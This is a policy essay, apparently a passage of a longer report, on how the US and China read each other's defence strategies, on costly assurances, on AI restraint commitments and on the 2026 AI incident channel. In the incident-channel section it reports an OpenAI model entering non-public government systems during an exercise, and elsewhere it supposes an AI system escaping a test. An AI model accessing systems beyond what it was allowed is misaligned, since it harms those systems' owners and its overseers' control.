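*PLA Daily* had used nearly the same argument a month earlier about Trump's National Security Strategy, published in December 2025. Morris, Gao and Cheng, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, translated parts of the article. Its author called the strategy a "cost-cutting and efficiency-enhancing" plan for hegemony, and argued that the United States was pulling in its overstretched fingers to make a fist. Military commentators had an easier job in 2022, when the American text was harsher. A China Military article, reproduced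 in MEMRI's *PLA-Backed Chinese Outlet Reacts To United States' 2022 National Defense Strategy* (2022), reported that Washington now treated China as its "arch rival" and had increased the risk of nuclear conflict. The later, softer texts did not win over PLA writers, who had to argue instead that the mild wording was a disguise.

Some Chinese readers partly welcomed the new wording. On the website of the state broadcaster CGTN, Jiang Yuan (2026) called both the conciliatory tone and the accompanying military build-up sincere. The annual defence act, for example, allowed up to $1 billion for security cooperation with Taiwan. Jiang thought Beijing was getting a "mixed message". Zhang Gaosheng (2026), in *美新版国防战略报告的变与不变*, an article on what had and hadn't changed, saw room for a better atmosphere. He also warned against judging a strategy only by how often it mentions "China" or "Taiwan". According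 to CSIS, he did not think the new wording meant that Washington had relaxed its efforts to contain China.

### Why one case can't isolate the effect of wording

The ministry was politer in 2026, but the American wording may not have been the reason. AFP's *China warns US attempts to contain it 'doomed to fail'* (2026) noted that Trump was due in Beijing in April, so Chinese officials had reason to be polite about almost any American document. The Pentagon had also drafted the strategy during trade talks, and according to CSIS, arguments within the administration about China reportedly delayed its release while those talks went on. The better relationship may have produced both the soft text and the mild reply.

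The December National Security Strategy provides a rough check because it was firmer, naming Taiwan and making "military overmatch" a way of deterring a conflict there. Morris and colleagues report that the Chinese ministry still replied fairly mildly, objecting to the use of Taiwan against China but also asking Washington to "meet China halfway". Since the firmer text got a similar answer, the state of relations probably mattered more than the wording.

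Relations were much worse in 2022. China had suspended several military channels that August, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The US imposed the chip controls three weeks before it published the defence strategy. But a leaders' meeting was approaching then too. The ministry protested ten days before Biden and Xi met in Bali, so a coming summit evidently doesn't guarantee politeness.

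To separate these causes, a researcher would need many strategies with different wording, published when relations were similar. An experiment could instead give different versions of one strategy to similar groups of Chinese readers. Neither method would show whether the wording changed Chinese military plans, which is what an American drafter would most want to know.

### Silence and Made in China 2025

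The 2026 strategy never mentioned Taiwan. Jiang Yuan read the omission as a deliberate softening, while China Daily saw a transactional government keeping its options open so it could keep profiting from arms sales. CSIS thought the strategy's reference to the island chain covered Taiwan anyway. Each reader could interpret the omission according to what they already thought of Washington.

China had already tried silence on a larger scale. In May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and information technology. It aimed for China to supply 40 per cent of its own core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025.

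American officials read the plan as a programme to replace foreign companies, first in China and then elsewhere. The US Trade Representative cited it heavily in a March 2018 report on Chinese technology policy, and the Trump administration then aimed tariffs at the industries in the plan. The self-sufficiency targets gave foreign suppliers good reason to worry. But in October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence claimed that the Communist Party was using the plan to try to control 90 per cent of the world's most advanced industries, a target that does not appear in it.

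By then the name was disappearing from Chinese official texts. Reuters reported in June 2018 that officials had told state media to play it down. Xinhua had used the name more than 140 times in the first five months of that year and then stopped. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang left it out of his annual report to the legislature, where it had appeared every year since the launch.

China continued the policy behind Made in China 2025 after Xinhua dropped the name in 2018. The five-year plan of 2021 kept the emphasis on manufacturing and technological self-reliance, and in 2024 the government set up a third state fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The US Trade Representative told Congress in its annual reports that public references to Made in China 2025 had subsided, reportedly on orders from Beijing, but that China clearly remained committed to the plan's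 goals. Marco Rubio, then a senator, published a study of the plan's results in September 2024.

The Americans were right that the policy had survived. The silence was weaker evidence if they took it as proof of hostile intent, since a government with modest aims might also drop a slogan that was attracting tariffs. Dropping the name did not stop Washington from imposing the first tariffs in July 2018. Chinese officials also lost a chance to correct errors such as Pence's, because they could hardly explain a plan they had stopped mentioning. The American reaction might have been worse if Beijing had kept promoting the name, but there is little sign that dropping it reassured anyone.

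In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were considering a successor plan and might give it another name to avoid Western criticism. A new name might delay that criticism for a few months, but foreign analysts would soon compare the plan's targets with the old ones.

### What an assurance is worth

A reader again puts the chance that a rival is expansionist at 40 per cent, and the rival then publishes an assurance that requires it to give up nothing. If 80 per cent of security seekers and 60 per cent of expansionists would give this assurance, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The odds that the rival is expansionist fall from 2:3 to 1:2, and the reader's estimate falls to 33 per cent.

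An assurance that requires a sacrifice lowers a rival's suspicion much more, even though fewer governments of either kind would give it. If 50 per cent of security seekers and only 5 per cent of expansionists would give it, the ratio is 0.1, and the rival's estimate of the chance that the government is expansionist falls to about 6 per cent.

| Assurance | Security seekers that would give it | Expansionists that would give it | Estimate if given | Estimate if withheld |
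|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costless | 80% | 60% | 33% | 57% |
| Costly | 50% | 5% | 6% | 56% |

The last column shows that once most peaceful governments give a certain assurance, a government that leaves it out looks worse, even if giving it proves little. A drafter who deletes last year's reassuring sentence to save space may therefore alarm foreign readers needlessly. For the costly assurance, the rise to 56 per cent comes partly from peaceful governments that found it too demanding to give, so readers should be slow to treat a refusal as proof of bad intentions.

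Even a fall in a rival's estimate from 40 to 33 per cent can matter. A government that would start a new weapons programme at any estimate above 35 per cent would now hold back, while one with a threshold of 10 per cent would still go ahead. Assurances that require no sacrifice are therefore most useful with rivals who are close to changing their minds.

These percentages also depend on how readers respond. If soft wording regularly wins concessions, more expansionists will use it. Once 80 per cent of them do, the ratio is one, so soft wording no longer moves the estimate from 40 per cent.

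In Powers and Strange's experiment, speeches expressing satisfaction reassured people only when the country also behaved well. The 2026 strategy seems to reflect this, since it promises to show America's desire for peace "through our behavior". The promise would have been easier to check if the strategy had specified a number of meetings between the two armed forces and a date. In January, the American behaviour most visible to Chinese readers was a large arms sale to Taiwan the month before.

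### Making restraint credible with powerful AI

A country would need to give much stronger assurances if it seemed about to gain overwhelming power from AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest call the use of such power against another country's survival "trampling". They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but a rival that believed it was might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

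Their simplest model shows how a promise can work without revealing anything about the government that makes it. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain *V* by trampling a rival, but would lose *m*, mainly in reputation, by breaking a public promise not to do so. It will keep the promise only if

$$m \geq V$$

If this holds, aggressive and restrained governments alike will make the promise and keep it. The likelihood ratio is one, so the rival still doesn't know which kind it faces, but it is safe and has no reason to attack. If *V* is 100 and a government loses only 10 by breaking the promise, the promise is worthless. Patell and Guest fear that *V* could be enormous, so most of their proposals would either increase that loss or remove the means of breaking the promise.

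| Proposal | How it might reassure a rival | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would refuse to help with trampling | Models don't always obey these documents, and the government could change them |
| Tell more members of Congress about secret AI weapons | More people could object | The new rule might suggest that such weapons are coming |
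| Consult Congress before a first strike | A president who ignored Congress would pay a political price | A badly worded law might not cover an AI attack |
| Keep American AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host could seize or destroy them | The loss might look small to a country that AI had made rich |
| Build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | They couldn't strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
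| Shut down key American systems automatically after an American first strike | Nobody would have to decide on the punishment | An enemy could trigger it with false evidence |

Some of these ideas have partial precedents. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, included a "snapback" procedure that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

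The proposal on Congress shows how much can depend on a definition. A 2014 bill, which never became law, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-driven attack might fall outside that definition because it could involve no troops and be over in a day.

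A rival would also have to believe that the United States had no secret AI systems outside the rules. Proving this might require checks on large amounts of American computing power, which would be intrusive and could expose valuable technology.

Patell and Guest concede that no single measure would be enough and that the United States is very unlikely to accept the most drastic ones today. Even the proposal on model behaviour conflicts with Hegseth's AI memorandum. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon would have to publicly reverse itself to ask for models that refused certain orders, and Chinese analysts would notice the reversal.

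Patell and Guest are more hopeful about rivals who aren't sure that the United States will gain such power or would abuse it. Such rivals may need only enough reassurance to make a preventive war look like a bad gamble. Several modest measures together might provide that. For instance, Patell and Guest suggest that a new Pentagon committee on the future of AI could declare that the United States will not use powerful AI for first strikes.

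They also answer the complaint that restraint is a concession to adversaries. A preventive war would be extremely costly for the United States even if it won, so Americans would gain from making one less likely. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

### Objections to soft wording

A government can use friendly language to hide a build-up, as some critics of soft wording fear, but the 2026 strategy announced its build-up in the same pages as its assurances, and few Chinese readers seem to have been fooled. The more realistic danger is that a government deceives itself about the other side. CSIS warned that Beijing had an incentive to promote the idea of a fresh start so that Washington would overlook Chinese pressure on American allies. An official who welcomes a rival's friendly language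 should therefore keep checking the rival's purchases and operations.

Soft wording might also weaken deterrence. Beyond the Horizon argued that leaving Taiwan out of the strategy could make Chinese leaders doubt that the United States would intervene in a crisis. The concern is reasonable, although the White House had named Taiwan only a month earlier. But it applies to vagueness about what a government will defend, not to a promise about what it won't attack. Such a promise can even strengthen deterrence, because a rival that expects to be attacked anyway has little reason to heed a threat. Drafters can therefore soften their language about aims while keeping their commitments firm.

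The objection that other officials will drown out a careful text is harder to answer. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, which came out a month before the strategy and stressed China's preparations for a conflict over Taiwan. Hegseth himself had promised "Military AI Dominance" two weeks before he disclaimed any wish to dominate China. The press had also reported that his secret guidance of March 2025 called China the department's "sole pacing threat".

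A drafter can't control what cabinet members say, and repeating an assurance adds little if everyone knows the same office wrote every version. But contradictions within one department are easier to fix. Before either text came out, someone could have compared what "dominance" meant in the AI memorandum and in the draft strategy. If Hegseth meant having better AI than any rival, he could have said so. If he meant more, the disclaimer was misleading, and Chinese analysts were right to discount it.

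## Setting up talks and channels that correct misreadings

A Chinese official who is unsure what Hegseth meant by "dominance" could also ask him. Confidence-building measures are agreed practices, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, that make misreadings less likely without limiting weapons. Governments have mostly used them for ships, missiles and troops, but they could help with published strategies too.

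The simplest use of talks is to let readers ask questions. A Chinese planner could ask whether "denial defense" includes strikes on bases in mainland China. An American could ask whether China's promise to keep "all relevant weapon systems" under human control, which appeared only in English, is policy. Authors can also volunteer explanations, such as that an alarming sentence came out of a budget fight. A government can also tell the other that a document is coming. If Beijing had told Washington in the spring of 2025 that it would announce a governance plan in Shanghai that July, fewer Americans would have read the plan as a reply to their own.

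A private explanation can settle what a phrase means, but it doesn't prove that the government will act accordingly. If Hegseth's staff replied that "denial defense" excluded strikes on the mainland, Chinese analysts would still have to compare that answer with the missiles the Pentagon was buying.

### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so neither leader had to react immediately to something he might have misheard. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

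The hotline proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson sent aircraft to the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

Before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. Under the agreement, the two navies had to keep a safe distance, use common signals, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and normally give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Officers from both sides met privately every year to review incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. By a common estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974, though better relations in those years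 probably contributed.

Both measures were narrow, and the people who ran them used them constantly. Neither required the two governments to trust each other's aims, since even a captain who hated communism wanted to avoid colliding with a Soviet destroyer. AI incidents are harder to handle this way because the cause of a failure may be hidden in software that its owner doesn't fully understand, whereas a captain can see where the other ship is.

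### American and Chinese talks since 2024

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they wrote down | What is known to have followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint commitments | Separate summaries | No second round under Biden |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nearly the same sentence in each side's summary | No known joint definitions or checks |
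| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | A Chinese statement | Talks in New York in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Two lists, with different names for both | More discussion in Shenzhen, but no public sign that the channel is working |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some form of human control over AI | No known joint text | Another leaders' meeting due in mid-December |

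At Geneva, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, thinks the meeting made AI a "standing item" in official talks. That is a generous assessment, since the next official dialogue on AI came more than two years later.

The nuclear statement is the best recorded of these agreements. Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle too. Britain and France made a similar declaration with the United States in 2022, so Russia is the important country that has yet to do so. Colin Kahl, who led the American team on the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries, suggests adding a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He proposed this in an article with Sun and Melanie Sisson of Brookings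 (Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*).

An analyst who read only the American summary of the May 2026 Beijing summit would have missed the agreement on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything as of 19 September.

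Even an offer of talks can be misread. When Reuters reported in July that the dialogue would begin in September, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted it because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). Americans would make the same mistake if they saw China's interest in talks as a sign of weakness, because a government that is ahead can also want to avoid accidents.

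The New York talks took place on 20 September, alongside trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers them in a single sentence. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, so his remarks were a poor guide to what his officials were discussing.

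The two governments published their lists of results on 26 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But "super intelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning than "AI", so a Chinese duty officer could reasonably ask whether an accident with an ordinary chatbot counts as an "SI incident".

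The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese list doesn't include this, and two days later Guo was still using the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Xi may have been polite about the new name without adopting it.

A journalist then asked Guo whether the channel reflected the American preference for a narrow focus on safety, and whether China was changing its position. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported that Guo accepted neither suggestion and repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that he also called the dialogue part of building a stable relationship with Washington. Beijing can therefore support the channel without accepting it as a substitute for global rules.

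### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on television in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, quotes the Chinese account. The differences are clearest for a ship's defence system that uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles by itself:

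| Account | What the leaders agreed | Would it rule out the defence system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Probably |
| Bessent, in the same interview | AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" | Probably not |
| Chinese government | AI should be "always under human control" | Only if switching the system on doesn't count as control |

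Trump was even vaguer. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The military agreement that Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

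Xi may have stated a general principle that Bessent heard as a military promise. China had been using the same language before Shenzhen. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) is the title of an article on Xi's September talks with Trump. If Xi only repeated that phrase, he made no new concession. Alternatively, he may have agreed to something specific about weapons that Chinese officials preferred not to publish.

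Earlier summits offer a precedent for each explanation. In September the White House reported an agreement on vocabulary that China never confirmed. In May, however, China reported an AI dialogue that the White House left out of its account, and the dialogue took place. An omission from one government's account is therefore weak evidence that nothing was agreed.

The difference, like the mismatch between the two glossaries' definitions of autonomous weapons, could lead to accusations of cheating later. The two governments could prevent this by exchanging one agreed sentence in both languages and a few examples of what it covers.

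Washington also tightened its chip controls that week with its rule on remote access to data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. Chinese officials who see the controls as containment may doubt this, but they still met Trump.

### What the experts' dialogue achieved

Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of their Track II dialogue since October 2019, about two a year. Its most tangible products are project reports, the terminology reports, and the article by Sisson, Kahl and Sun, in which members of both delegations discuss practical measures.

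Participants in the dialogue think it has done more than that. Xiao Qian writes that such exchanges help reduce misunderstanding and that many experts on both sides share similar worries about where AI is heading. Sun values them for keeping communication going and building agreement among experts that officials can later use. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American specialists, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draw on seven years of the dialogue to argue for continuing such talks despite the rivalry.

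These are the views of people who spent years on the project, and nobody has published a test of whether participants became better at predicting the other government's behaviour. The project could still plausibly influence officials, because people who move between think tanks and government can take what they have learned with them. Kahl, for example, ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023.

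### Topics the two sides already treat alike

A new dialogue needs subjects on which officials can make progress. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. They read each text in its original language, extracted 430 passages on particular risks or ways of governing AI, and judged how far the two countries' views overlapped. They left out international declarations to see what each country told its own people.

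| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and the public together |
| Moderate | Bias; systems nobody can explain; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities; poor performance in unfamiliar conditions | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; testing models, including by simulated attack |
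| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs; legal liability; trial schemes |

Similar words can still refer to different concerns. Americans worried that AI might make chemical weapons easier to build than an internet search would. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals but classified it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Both countries would call this safety testing, but a model could pass one test and fail the other.

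The study also shares some of the attribution problems that affect individual documents. Nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies, and two of the Chinese texts were draft laws by scholars. About 85 per cent of the American passages came from the executive branch, especially President Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked. The researchers point this out and expect American interest in standards and in some talks with China to continue. A negotiator should still check each overlap against current policy.

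The strongest overlaps are on subjects unlikely to start a war. Discussing them could help officials get used to working together, but agreeing that chatbots should be reliable reveals little about either government's intentions. The weak overlap on disclosure and risk assessment matters more for the incident channel, because its operators will have to decide how serious an event is and how much to reveal. However, the study compared domestic rules, and the two governments might find it easier to agree on a short list of rules for dealing with each other.

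### A checklist for the incident channel

| Question | What is public about the 2026 channel | A workable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | No operators named | Duty officers day and night who can reach the armed forces and AI companies |
| What triggers it? | A "serious" incident, with no definition | Agreed examples, plus anything the other side could mistake for an attack |
| How fast is a reply due? | Bessent expects swift warnings | An acknowledgement within an hour and a first explanation within a day |
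| Are strategy documents on the agenda? | No sign of it | A meeting twice a year between people who draft them and people who read them |

Most of the officials leading the talks work on economic policy. In New York, Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and they also negotiated over trade. Both have access to their presidents, but neither has command over the military. The two militaries are working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication, so a runaway military AI system could be left out of both arrangements unless someone decides in advance who calls whom. A tariff dispute could also shut down the AI channel if the same officials run it and the trade talks.

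AI companies have to be involved because they will often know about an incident first. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing might have seen an American intelligence operation. Washington couldn't have corrected them until OpenAI told it what had happened.

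In the same article, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries have no shared standard for when an incident deserves a call. Operators would get too many trivial reports if the threshold were too low, and would miss the unusual event that frightens the other side if it were too high. Sisson offers a starting point by separating technical failures from deliberate and unauthorised uses of military AI. But the foreign government sees only the action and its effects, not the cause. A good threshold would therefore depend on how an event looks to that government, even if the side responsible knows it is harmless.

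Kahl proposes standard procedures for these calls, and codes or other checks to confirm that no one has faked a message with AI. He also wants both sides to announce exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems in advance, and to exchange the principles they use to test military AI without handing over code. Sun wants regular records of systems that behave unexpectedly, such as a drone that misidentifies a target. Either government might refuse to share such records because they show an enemy where a weapon is weak, so agreeing on categories of failure is a more realistic start.

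Strategy documents need a slower procedure than incidents. Each government could send written questions about a new text, and the other could answer in its own language with an agreed translation. China might ask what "dynamic pressure" means in Hegseth's AI memorandum, and the United States might ask what an "intelligentized" air defence brigade is allowed to do without an order. The two governments should keep these exchanges off the incident line, which has to stay clear for emergencies.

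### Unanswered calls

American officials have good reason to doubt that Beijing will answer their calls in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and for hours the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for talking. The refusal was therefore a form of protest that better equipment would not have prevented.

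A channel that one side might not answer can make a crisis worse. Suppose a power network fails, and officials think it equally likely that a rival attacked it or that the rival's AI system escaped from a test. They expect 90 per cent of governments that had caused such an accident to explain it by the deadline, and 60 per cent of attackers to falsely give the same explanation. If an explanation arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If none arrives, it rises to 80 per cent. But if the rival ignores calls in most crises, whether or not it is guilty, its silence is very weak evidence of an attack, and the officials will have become more alarmed without good reason.

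The content of a reply also matters. If it includes technical details that let the victim stop the program, 80 per cent of governments that had an accident might send it, but only 10 per cent of attackers might. The estimated probability of an attack then falls to about 11 per cent.

Regular use of the line should help. Duty officers who exchange a test message every day and report small incidents every month don't need a minister's permission to acknowledge a large one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a "habit of talking" between the two capitals. The two governments could also agree that using the line is not a diplomatic favour, so that neither gives anything up by answering. China might still suspend the line, as it did several military channels in 2022, so American planners should have other ways of finding out what happened.

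### Stalling, deception and real conflicts

A government that is behind in AI might also use talks to stall, asking its rival to hold off on new controls while they negotiate and then dragging out the negotiations. The simplest protection is to make no concessions in exchange for meetings. Washington went ahead with its chip rule in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, so the talks evidently didn't stop it. The two sides could also set dates for small results, such as a first test of the channel. Several missed dates would be some evidence of stalling, though bureaucracies miss deadlines for many other reasons.

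Deception through private channels is a more serious problem. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev used one to assure the Kennedys that he was sending no offensive missiles to Cuba. Governments should check private messages as carefully as public ones, and should give more weight to an explanation of an AI incident if engineers can confirm part of it.

No channel can resolve a real conflict of aims. If China means to take Taiwan by force and the United States means to prevent it, explaining their plans clearly might confirm each side's worst fears. Sun warns that technical measures won't keep the peace without political trust. But the Soviet and American navies had fewer dangerous encounters after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, even though they remained enemies. China and the United States might fight over Taiwan, but they have no reason to fight over a software fault, and a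 channel could help them avoid doing so.

### Measuring success

Counting meetings would show only that people met. The incident channel should be easier to assess, by timing how quickly each side answers unannounced test messages, including at night and on public holidays. The number of reported incidents is harder to interpret, because it will probably rise at first if the channel works and officials start reporting things they used to hide. A better measure would be the share of serious incidents that the other government first learned about through the channel rather than from its spies or the press.

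An outsider can compare the two governments' accounts of a summit. If their accounts of the Miami meeting in December 2026 use the same terms and list the same commitments, that will be an improvement on Shenzhen.

The United States could run something close to an experiment to test whether asking China about its strategy documents improves American understanding. Analysts could list 20 disputed phrases from Chinese texts and write down what they expect China to do in the next year if their reading of each phrase is right. American diplomats would then ask about ten of the phrases, chosen at random, and the analysts would revise their forecasts based on the answers. If they predicted Chinese conduct better for those ten phrases than for the others, the talks would have improved their understanding. If the answers made them less worried but their predictions no more accurate, the talks might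 be helping China mislead them.
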